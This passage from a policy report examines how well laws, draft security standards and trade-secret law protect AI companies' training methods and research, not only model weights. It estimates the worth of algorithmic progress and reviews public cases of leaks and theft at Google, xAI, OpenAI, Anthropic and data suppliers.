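The draft's rules on buildings explicitly mention theft of algorithmic intellectual property. A company would choose which of the government's construction rules to follow according to the threats it prioritises. These might be only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or they might also include sabotage, AI systems acting on their own and the theft of algorithms. The draft doesn't specify which rules apply to which threat. A company worried only about weights could therefore build a cheaper facility and later find it unsuitable for protecting research. That mistake would be costly because the draft concentrates on measures that companies have to plan years ahead.

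The standard's five sensitivity levels apply to jobs rather than assets. A company sets each person's level by their access to protected models and critical infrastructure, and the top level is for people who look after the weights. Higher levels bring stricter vetting and obligations. For instance, staff at the third level have to report foreign contacts, and those at the fifth accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. A researcher who knows the company's best training recipe but never handles the weights might therefore rank fairly low.

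But only people at the fifth level may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and every access point to the outer network is in one of those rooms. Researchers would therefore need either the highest level of vetting or an escort from that level all day. Either arrangement would protect secrets better than the job definitions suggest, but would be hard to provide for hundreds of people.

This is only version 0.1, and later versions will add many ordinary controls from existing government standards. The emphasis on weights may also be partly because people began to discuss other assets only recently. In *Security*, the task force's leader said that theft of algorithmic secrets "has not been part of the discussion as much yet".

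### Laws and codes

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. That would explain why the laws share the frameworks' focus on weights.

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security. It mentions trade secrets only to let developers redact them from what they publish.

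SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, including theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury. Theft of a training recipe isn't a listed incident, so a developer could lose its most important research to a foreign government without having to report it under this law.

New York's legislature passed a somewhat broader bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It called for reasonable protections against unauthorized access to "frontier models" and listed the theft or escape of model weights among reportable incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Neither the original nor the amended version sets out specific protections for algorithmic secrets.

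The EU AI Act comes closest to covering algorithmic secrets and other assets. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A recital, an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own, adds that "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" could help. The recital names three of the assets in the table, but it presents securing them as a way to protect the model and leaves the details to others.

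The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives the details. Its security measures focus on unreleased model parameters, access to them through interfaces, insider threats and checks that the defences work. OpenAI's framework uses almost the same headings. The security measures in METR's (2025) template framework, which is based mainly on the code, are also for unreleased weights. Some of the code's general measures, such as those against network intrusion and insiders, would protect research too, but the code doesn't set a goal for how secure research should be.

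Under the code, a company must also keep up the measures until it releases the model's parameters for public download or securely deletes them. It doesn't need them for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This makes sense for weights, because a thief gains very little from stealing an obsolete model. But the recipe behind that model may still be secret, and useful for training a better one.

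### A gap that an audit could miss

Most of these texts give specific protections only to weights, which a reader could easily miss by checking only whether they cover "information security". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks that company policies and regulations address. It marks information security as fully included in company policies, in the Californian and New York laws and in the EU code. But its definition of information security includes the theft of "sensitive research", so "fully included" is too generous for most of these texts.

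The same paper warns of a company with "strong product security, weak security of trade secrets". Such a company might protect its public service well, with secure logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, while leaving its training systems, experiment records and code more exposed. An auditor who looked only at the public service would approve it and miss the larger risk, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company.

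But the risks they describe mostly involve weights. Their main example is a thief who takes the weights and runs the model without the safeguards built into the public service. They say less about what a thief could do with the experiment records.

They also want auditors to compare a company's practices with its own policies, with regulations and with industry best practices. A company whose policy covers only weights could protect its research poorly and still pass the first comparison. Under current laws, it might also pass the second. The auditor would then have to rely on best practices, which are much less settled for algorithmic secrets than for weights.

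### What trade-secret law protects

Training recipes do have legal protection in the United States as trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers almost any technical or business information, written down or not, that is valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily work it out. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

US trade secret law is much broader than the security frameworks. It can cover weights, code, training methods and datasets, including a dataset built from public material if the selection is valuable and secret. It can also cover failed experiments. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, includes expensive research proving that a process won't work.

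Trade-secret law allows people to discover the same method independently or work it out from a product they obtained legitimately. It would therefore not stop a competitor from reproducing an idea that it could infer from a model's behaviour. Distillation is more complicated because a company shows its model's outputs to customers. The company usually has to rely on its terms of service or argue that the customer obtained the outputs improperly.

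Employees may also take their general skills and experience to a new job. A company can sue an engineer who brings a confidential recipe to a competitor, but it can't claim everything the engineer learned about training models. The boundary between general skills and trade secrets is often unclear. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, also voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. Under the federal act, a court can't stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know.

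Trade-secret law encourages some protection in advance. A company that never restricted access to a recipe may have no trade secret to defend, so its lawyers have a reason to ask for access controls and confidentiality agreements. But the law requires only "reasonable measures", a test for ordinary business disputes that a company could easily meet and still be unable to stop an intelligence service.

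Otherwise, the law mostly acts after a loss. A court can order people not to use or disclose a secret, even before they have used it if the owner shows a real threat. It can also award damages, plus up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. Prosecutors can seek up to 10 years in prison for commercial theft and up to 15 years for theft that benefits a foreign government. These penalties may deter an employee who plans to stay in the country, but they are much less likely to deter a state or a thief beyond the reach of American courts.

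All of this depends on the owner finding out about the leak. Someone who copies a weights file may leave a trace in the network logs, but a company might never learn that a former employee had described a method over dinner. If a competitor later uses the same method, the company has to show that the competitor got it from the leak rather than its own research, which is hard in a field where rivals often reach similar ideas within months.

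Even if a company wins a trade secret case, it can't make its method secret again. It can seek damages, but the court then has to decide how much the method was worth.

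## Measurements of what algorithmic progress is worth

Algorithmic secrets have no market price, so researchers usually express their worth in compute. They pick a level of performance and track how much compute developers need to reach it. If a 2023 model matches a 2021 model with a quarter of the training compute, efficiency has quadrupled in two years, or doubled each year. Some of that gain may come from better training data, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the usual term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

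### The threefold estimate

RAND's 2026 study relies on an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers, and compared how well each one predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Developers rarely retrain a model to match an old score exactly, so the researchers fitted a formula to the whole set. It starts from a known scaling law, in which a model's prediction error (its loss) falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D grow:

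loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

The other letters are constants estimated from the data. Ho and colleagues then multiply N and D by factors that grow steadily each year to represent better methods. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates together give the growth in effective compute.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The interval is wide partly because developers adopted better algorithms and bigger computers at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The estimate leaves out post-training.

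### Estimates since 2025

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues instead used benchmark scores, which do reflect post-training. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. To isolate the effect of extra compute, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. They counted any further improvement at the frontier as algorithmic progress, and concluded that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

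That figure depends heavily on which of Meta's Llama models are used for comparison. The first two generations imply fivefold and fourfold gains a year, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The plausible range across all three is a factor of 1 to 50 a year.

Better methods also make finished models cheaper to run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. They then looked only at open models and adjusted for falling chip prices, to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, which left a fall of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined an estimate of this kind with three based on training and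 got an improvement of 2.5 times a year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, published a much higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the first model to reach each capability level with the later models that matched it using the least compute, and puts the gain at 16 to 60 times a year. One reader replied that the result comes mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Measuring from an inefficient model makes the later gains look larger.

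| Estimate | What it tracks | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given benchmark capability | 6× | 1–50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Cost of running open models at a given score, after removing hardware gains | 3× | Not stated |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | One estimate of running costs pooled with three of training compute | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
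| MIRI, 2025 | Training compute needed to catch up with an existing model | No single figure | 16–60× |

Three to six times a year is a reasonable working range for training, though the true figure could lie outside it.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. By contrast, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues attributed only 5 to 40% of performance gains to algorithms and the rest to more compute.

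Both could be right, because they cover different periods and Kaplan includes post-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, so a method that looked only at pretraining loss would have found almost no progress. Kaplan can see data that outsiders can't, but didn't give an annual rate. Anthropic also has a stake in the point, since it wants laws to apply at lower levels of training compute.

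### From annual progress to the value of a theft

If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a thief who gains t years of insights multiplies its effective compute by g^t. The table shows this multiplier for four values of g: the bottom of the range from 2024, the two central estimates, and the bottom of MIRI's range.

| Annual gain (g) | Six months of insights | One year | Two years | Insights worth ten times the compute |
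|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.3× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 47 months |
| 3 | 1.7× | 3× | 9× | 25 months |
| 6 | 2.4× | 6× | 36× | 15 months |
| 16 | 4× | 16× | 256× | 10 months |

Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. If algorithmic progress improves compute efficiency sixfold a year, that would correspond to a lead of 15 to 31 months.

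If g = 3, a thief that stole 25 months of algorithmic insights could match a competitor that has ten times as many chips but lacks those insights. The thief would still trail the company it stole from, which has the same insights and ten times the thief's chips.

The formula assumes that the thief gets every insight from the period, could not have obtained any of them otherwise, and can use them all immediately. It also assumes that progress is steady and that an insight is worth the same to a small laboratory as to a large one.

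Algorithmic progress may not be steady. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. If better methods caused much of that, the algorithmic secrets developed in a month are worth more now than in 2023. But more compute also lowers loss, and Radar Digital notes that measured gains in capability have not sped up as much.

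### Gains that depend on scale

Some techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this with the transformer and the LSTM, the older network design that the transformer replaced in language models. According to Forethought's summary in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, switching from the LSTM to the transformer helped as much as using about six times more compute in training runs of about 10^15 operations, and 28 times more at 10^17. The researchers extrapolated to 91 times at the scale the transformer's inventors used when they introduced it in 2017.

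Between the two measured points, a hundredfold increase in compute made the transformer 4.7 times more valuable. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute would therefore have got a little less than half the benefit. Frontier runs are far larger than these experiments, so the same ratio may not apply to them. The transformer's overall value is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, using a statistical model, that it was worth a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

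Because algorithmic gains depend on scale, g^t overstates the benefit to a thief with little compute. It is more accurate for a rival laboratory that trains at nearly the same scale as its victim. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) draws a similar distinction for chip export controls. Techniques that work at any scale can spread despite the controls, but a country short of chips would benefit less from the techniques that need large training runs, and those techniques often bring the biggest improvements.

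However, a thief might not need as much compute as outsiders had assumed. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 32,000 chips could complete a 10^26-operation run in three months. A criminal group would still have far too few chips, but more companies and states could manage a run of this size than one ten times larger.

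In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argued that this is bad news for proposals to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replied that the statement covers only "most" of the models, so the most capable ones may have used more.

### Gains that come from better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains from better data from the gains from better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe and a public dataset, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Over the whole period, at 10^19 operations, better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and better recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase.

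Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. This is well below the threefold estimate, possibly because the models were so small. Data accounts for about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal weight to equal percentage improvements.

If the same held for frontier models, a thief who stole only the architecture and training settings would miss most of the value. The thief would also need the filtered dataset, or the filtering methods and the time to apply them to another large collection of text. The company would then have to protect its data and filtering methods as carefully as its model designs.

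But Patel and Han give good reasons to expect a different split in larger models. Poor training examples harm small models more because they have little capacity. They also argue that model research has mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing runs from becoming unstable or exhausting the chips' memory. Their experiments were too small to run into most of these problems. For a thief attempting its first very large run, a method that keeps training stable could be worth far more than a factor of 3.7.

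### A few large insights or many small ones

The formula gives the value of everything a developer learned in a period, but most leaks would reveal only part of that knowledge. The value of a partial leak depends on whether progress comes from a few breakthroughs or from many small improvements.

If efficiency triples in a year through 20 equally useful changes, each one raises it by about 6%, so a thief who learns one gains little. If a single change instead accounts for 72% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, that change alone is equivalent to having 2.2 times as much compute.

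*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains up to 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and most of the rest to a correction in how developers balance model size against training data. It describes long periods of gradual refinement with occasional major changes.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations in the pretraining of just two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Some were probably much more valuable than others. A comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* estimates that Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training), roughly doubles efficiency by itself.

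Developers published the two largest innovations in the historical record, so neither is evidence of how much a typical secret is worth. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether their current secrets are mostly small refinements, which a thief would have to steal in bulk, or include another change as important as the transformer.

### Know-how and the cost of finding out

A document may also omit what its authors know from experience, such as how to recognise a failing run or which settings to change on different chips. None of the efficiency estimates above measures how much of a gain remains when people without that experience use the recipe.

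Some indirect evidence comes from reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In late 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the capabilities of OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this kind of training. Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration only in late 2025, although by then DeepSeek's method had been public for most of a year and Anthropic had already released a reasoning model. If the same technique caused both accelerations, even a leading laboratory needed a long time to get its full benefit.

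METR attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) puts AI's share below half after accounting for growth in computing for experiments.

In another respect, g^t understates what a thief gains, because it leaves out the cost of discovery. Barnett found that among innovations that took significant resources to develop, the resources required doubled each year. A thief doesn't have to pay for that development or for the experiments that failed.

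This saving matters most to a laboratory with few chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, a laboratory with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute for experiments would progress at about 35% of the leader's speed, so it would need almost three years to discover what the leader discovers in one. The exponents are assumptions, but it is plausible that a secret can stay valuable for much longer to a thief that has too little compute to rediscover it quickly.

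### How long a secret stays exclusive

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a little over four months later, with a paper describing a similar approach. The method stayed secret for longer than that in total, because OpenAI had been using it for some time before the release. But competitors learned from the release that the general idea worked, which is often the most expensive thing to find out.

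DeepSeek's efficiency also looks less surprising beside the broader trend. By common outside estimates, its V3 model took about a sixth of the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would fall almost sevenfold over that time. V3 was also the better model, so DeepSeek probably beat the trend, but its efficiency can be explained without a stolen breakthrough.

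The same is true of the cost of running DeepSeek's models. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the cost of running DeepSeek's January 2025 model at roughly a tenth of prevailing rates. At the pace Gundlach and colleagues measured, prices for a given level of performance fall about tenfold in 12 to 17 months anyway.

Open-weight models in 2026 trail the best proprietary ones by about three to ten months, depending on the measure. If rivals also take that long to obtain the leaders' methods without stealing them, a thief who took every current secret would get those methods three to ten months early. That head start would be worth having 1.3 to 2.5 times as much compute at g = 3, and 1.6 to 4.5 times as much at g = 6. The advantage would fade as others caught up, unless the thief kept getting new secrets.

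However, the lag between models is a poor measure of how long a method stays secret. A rival can match a model's scores by using more compute, training on the model's outputs, or finding a different method that works equally well. In each case, the original method could remain secret and useful long after the scores converge.

The scores also don't show whether a rival rediscovered a method or got it from a leak. The R1 paper shows that DeepSeek understood its method well enough to explain it, but can't establish where every idea came from.

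The argument that secrets aren't worth protecting because rivals catch up within months depends on how they catch up. Better security would add little to the leader's advantage if rivals rely on their own research, but it could make the lag much longer if they rely on leaks. In that case, the 2026 figures would understate what the secrets are worth.

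## Recorded thefts and leaks of AI research

Court files, company statements and press reports show some of the ways research gets out of AI companies, but outsiders cannot see how much rivals learn from leaks. The table lists the main public cases, including the few that involved weights. The last column covers only measures designed for weights, such as central storage, narrow interfaces and caps on access. General measures such as logging and staff screening might have helped in several cases.

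| Case | What got out | Route | Would weight-specific measures have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Documents on AI chips, networking and cluster software | An engineer's personal cloud account | No |
| xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Source code | Engineers' personal devices and accounts | No |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of its technology | An outside hacker | No |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | A draft announcement of an unreleased model | A badly configured publishing system | No |
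| Anthropic, March 2026 | Source code of Claude Code | A packaging mistake | No |
| Mercor, 2026 | A training-data supplier's files | Compromised open-source software | No |
| NovelAI, 2022 | Source code and image-model weights | A breach of code repositories | Probably |
| Meta, 2023 | Weights of LLaMA | Someone with access to a restricted release | Only by preventing the release |
| Mistral, 2024 | A compressed copy of a model | A customer's employee | Probably, if the customer had never held a copy |

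### Departing employees

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

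Google took a long time to notice Ding's uploads. Prosecutors said in the first indictment that Ding had pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking app on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection. Google became suspicious in December 2023, after a further upload. It found the earlier ones after learning that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. The Wire China quotes Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, who had seen similar behaviour in other cases, "but not quite as blatantly", so a more discreet thief might well have escaped detection.

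A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

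Ding received 11 months and 29 days in prison, according to Rosen (2026) in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*. The sentencing guideline range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too little. In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

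The remaining convictions establish that Ding stole trade secrets, but not that anyone profited from them. His lawyer told the jury he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the victim's financial loss, so the low range suggests that the court attributed little or no loss to Google. That may be fair for this theft, but it means a thief who fails to exploit a valuable secret can expect a fairly light sentence.

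The files Ding copied were ordinary documents that an engineer could open at work. He could still have copied them even if Google had kept its model weights on an isolated network behind eight layers of defence.

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, made similar accusations when it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. Its *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of trade-secret theft, breach of contract, fraud and unlawful access to data. Li, one of the company's first engineers, had quit three days after selling about $7 million of shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). The company said it had helped arrange one of the sales because it wanted to keep him.

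xAI said it discovered the copying in a routine security review after Li had left, as PPC Land reported in *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. It alleged that Li had renamed and compressed files, deleted logs, and later admitted the theft in a handwritten document with a criminal defence lawyer present. At a hearing in September 2025, Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of the "entire code base".

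xAI also sued OpenAI, which had recruited Li, and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and again, permanently, in June. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* quotes Lin's first ruling, which says that Li and another engineer moved source code to personal devices but that nothing indicated OpenAI had encouraged them. This sounds like a finding against the two engineers, but it isn't one. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case at this stage, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough. Lin decided that they weren't enough to hold OpenAI responsible. The rulings did not decide what Li took.

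The suits between Apple and OpenAI concern consumer devices rather than AI models, and so far contain only allegations and denials. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026. OpenAI countersued in November, accusing Apple of rehiring someone who had worked at OpenAI for six months and taken documents about a new device and its hardware plans, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI also complained that Apple encourages staff to work on personal devices and accounts, then makes it hard for them to separate work material from personal material when they leave. Such a practice would make any company's secrets harder to control, because the company couldn't easily tell a theft from an old backup.

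### Recruitment

A researcher can take a method to a competitor without copying a file. When Meta set up a new AI laboratory in mid-2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced 11 senior hires from other companies, seven of them from OpenAI. They included people who had helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, which were trained with a method OpenAI had kept secret. The hires are not evidence that anyone broke a confidentiality agreement, but seven people who had worked on OpenAI's most important models were now choosing what Meta should try next.

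SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that two-year retention was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If the same rates applied to the 24 people who know a recipe in the earlier example, between five and nine of them would leave within two years. They wouldn't all go to competitors, and the people with the most sensitive knowledge may be more loyal or better paid than average. Even so, a company should expect several people who know a typical recipe to leave while the recipe is still useful.

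Companies can try to use contracts to slow the spread of secrets through departing staff. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind has used non-compete agreements in Britain to keep some staff away from rivals for up to a year on full pay. With rivals three to ten months behind, a year away would make much of what a researcher knows obsolete. Companies in California generally can't use non-competes. They can still use confidentiality agreements, which let people change jobs but forbid them to disclose secrets.

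The xAI case shows that a confidentiality agreement offers little protection during recruitment. xAI argued that Li had disclosed trade secrets in a presentation he gave to OpenAI while it was recruiting him. Lin ruled that xAI had failed to show this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She considered questions about past projects a routine part of hiring, and wrote that employers could otherwise face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

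This seems right as employment law. For security, it means a competitor can legally ask a series of candidates what they have been working on and leave each to judge what to omit. A candidate can also reveal a lot without stating a secret, for example by showing enthusiasm for one line of research and boredom with another.

Companies have mixed interests in stopping staff from moving to rivals, because they hire from those rivals too. OpenAI says that 400 people have come to it from Apple alone. A company that is ahead loses more from free movement than it gains, but it also needs to recruit, and strict employment terms make that harder.

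### Break-ins and accidents

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. According to The New York Times, which reported the breach in July 2024, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

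The forum breach is the closest public match to RAND's example of the recipe in a busy chat channel. Any barrier between the forum and the model systems may have worked perfectly, but it didn't protect the forum, where the hacker could read about the technology. Nobody has said publicly how detailed the discussions were, so the hacker could have learned anything from gossip to a usable method. After the breach, Aschenbrenner wrote to the board that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

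Anthropic had two accidental leaks within a week in March 2026. In the one that Fortune found, the company had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files from its blog in a data store that anyone could search. They included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, an unreleased model that the company described as a major advance, especially in cybersecurity. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up the publishing system, which made files public unless someone marked them private.

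The draft disclosed little about how Anthropic had trained the model, so a competitor couldn't have used it to replicate the training. It did disclose that a big improvement was possible and roughly where it lay. As with o1, this can help a rival decide whether to spend heavily on a larger training run. The advantage was probably small, because Anthropic announced the model within weeks.

Days later, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code, its programming tool, with a file that let anyone reconstruct the roughly 512,000 lines of original source code. A security researcher pointed this out publicly, and copies spread faster than Anthropic could have them taken down. Anthropic called the leak a packaging mistake rather than a security breach and said it had exposed no customer data or credentials.

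The code was for the software around the model, which gives it tools, manages its memory of a task and controls what it may do without approval. It contained neither weights nor training methods. Customers already had a scrambled version on their own machines, so a determined competitor could have worked out parts of it. The leak gave competitors readable code, with comments and features Anthropic hadn't released. Google's framework treats such surrounding systems as part of what makes AI useful for research, so the loss may have mattered more than a leak of ordinary product code.

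Access control would not have prevented either accident, because Anthropic's own publishing systems released the material. A check on outgoing files might have prevented them. The draft SL5 standard includes strong controls on what leaves a protected network, but a company still has to publish software and announcements, and someone has to decide correctly what goes in them.

### Suppliers

AI developers pay outside companies to recruit experts, write training examples and grade models' answers. These suppliers need to know what a developer wants its next model to do well, and sometimes how the developer plans to train it.

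In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers of AI training data, had left thousands of pages of project documents in publicly accessible Google Docs. Some of the pages were confidential instructions for work on models from Google, Meta and xAI. Scale AI had used open links because they made it easier to work with large numbers of contractors. The company said it would investigate.

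Mercor, another supplier, confirmed in spring 2026 that it was one of many companies affected by an attack through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool for connecting software to AI models. Hackers claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data, including source code and recordings of interviews. Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor and that OpenAI was investigating whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. None of the AI developers has publicly confirmed losing a training method.

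Even so, Meta's reaction suggests that a supplier's files can be sensitive. A set of tasks with scoring rules shows which abilities a developer is trying to improve and how it measures them. A rival could also train on the tasks. Patel and Han found that better data accounts for most of the recent efficiency gains in small models. If that is true more generally, suppliers hold a significant share of what is worth stealing.

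A supplier that serves several developers is also an attractive target, because one breach can expose all of them. A developer's weight security does not reduce this risk. The developer can send each supplier only part of a project. It can also require better security in the contract, but it then depends on the supplier to comply.

### Publication

The biggest transfers of AI methods have been voluntary. Google published the transformer in 2017. In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's size, training settings and data mix. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety.

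Other leading companies have also become more secretive. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on improving capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and made it harder to publish results that might help competitors. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford changed the criteria and the set of companies between the two years, so the true fall may be smaller.

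Google DeepMind still publishes a great deal, and Kaplan released Anthropic's pretraining losses in December 2026. But AI companies now mostly publish results, safety research and older methods, and leave out the details that would let someone reproduce a current model.

Chinese companies have released many of those details. DeepSeek's report on V3 described the architecture, the learning-rate schedule, a way to save compute by training with less precise numbers, and how the company arranged the work across its chips. The R1 report described the rewards used in reinforcement learning. Its section on unsuccessful attempts explained why two popular approaches hadn't worked for DeepSeek, and records of failure are among the assets a thief would most like to have.

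In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, Moonshot explained how it had changed the Muon optimizer to keep a very large training run stable. Moonshot said it then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. This is close to the kind of knowledge that Patel and Han expect to matter most at large scale.

Outsiders can learn a lot from these reports about how Chinese companies design and run their training, but much less about the data they train on. DeepSeek, for example, gave the total amount of text, 14.8 trillion tokens, but didn't release the dataset or describe its filtering in enough detail for anyone to rebuild it.

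Open publication makes some secrets worthless. If DeepSeek publishes a technique that OpenAI has kept secret, OpenAI gains nothing by still restricting it to a few dozen employees. A secretive company can also read everything its rivals publish without publishing its own research, so part of its lead may come from their openness. A company would have to keep checking its secrets against the published literature to decide which ones justify expensive protection.

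Publication also makes leaks harder to identify. When a team in Hangzhou publishes a method that a team in San Francisco was using privately, the most likely explanation may be that both built on the same earlier papers, but a thief could also point to those papers to hide the theft.

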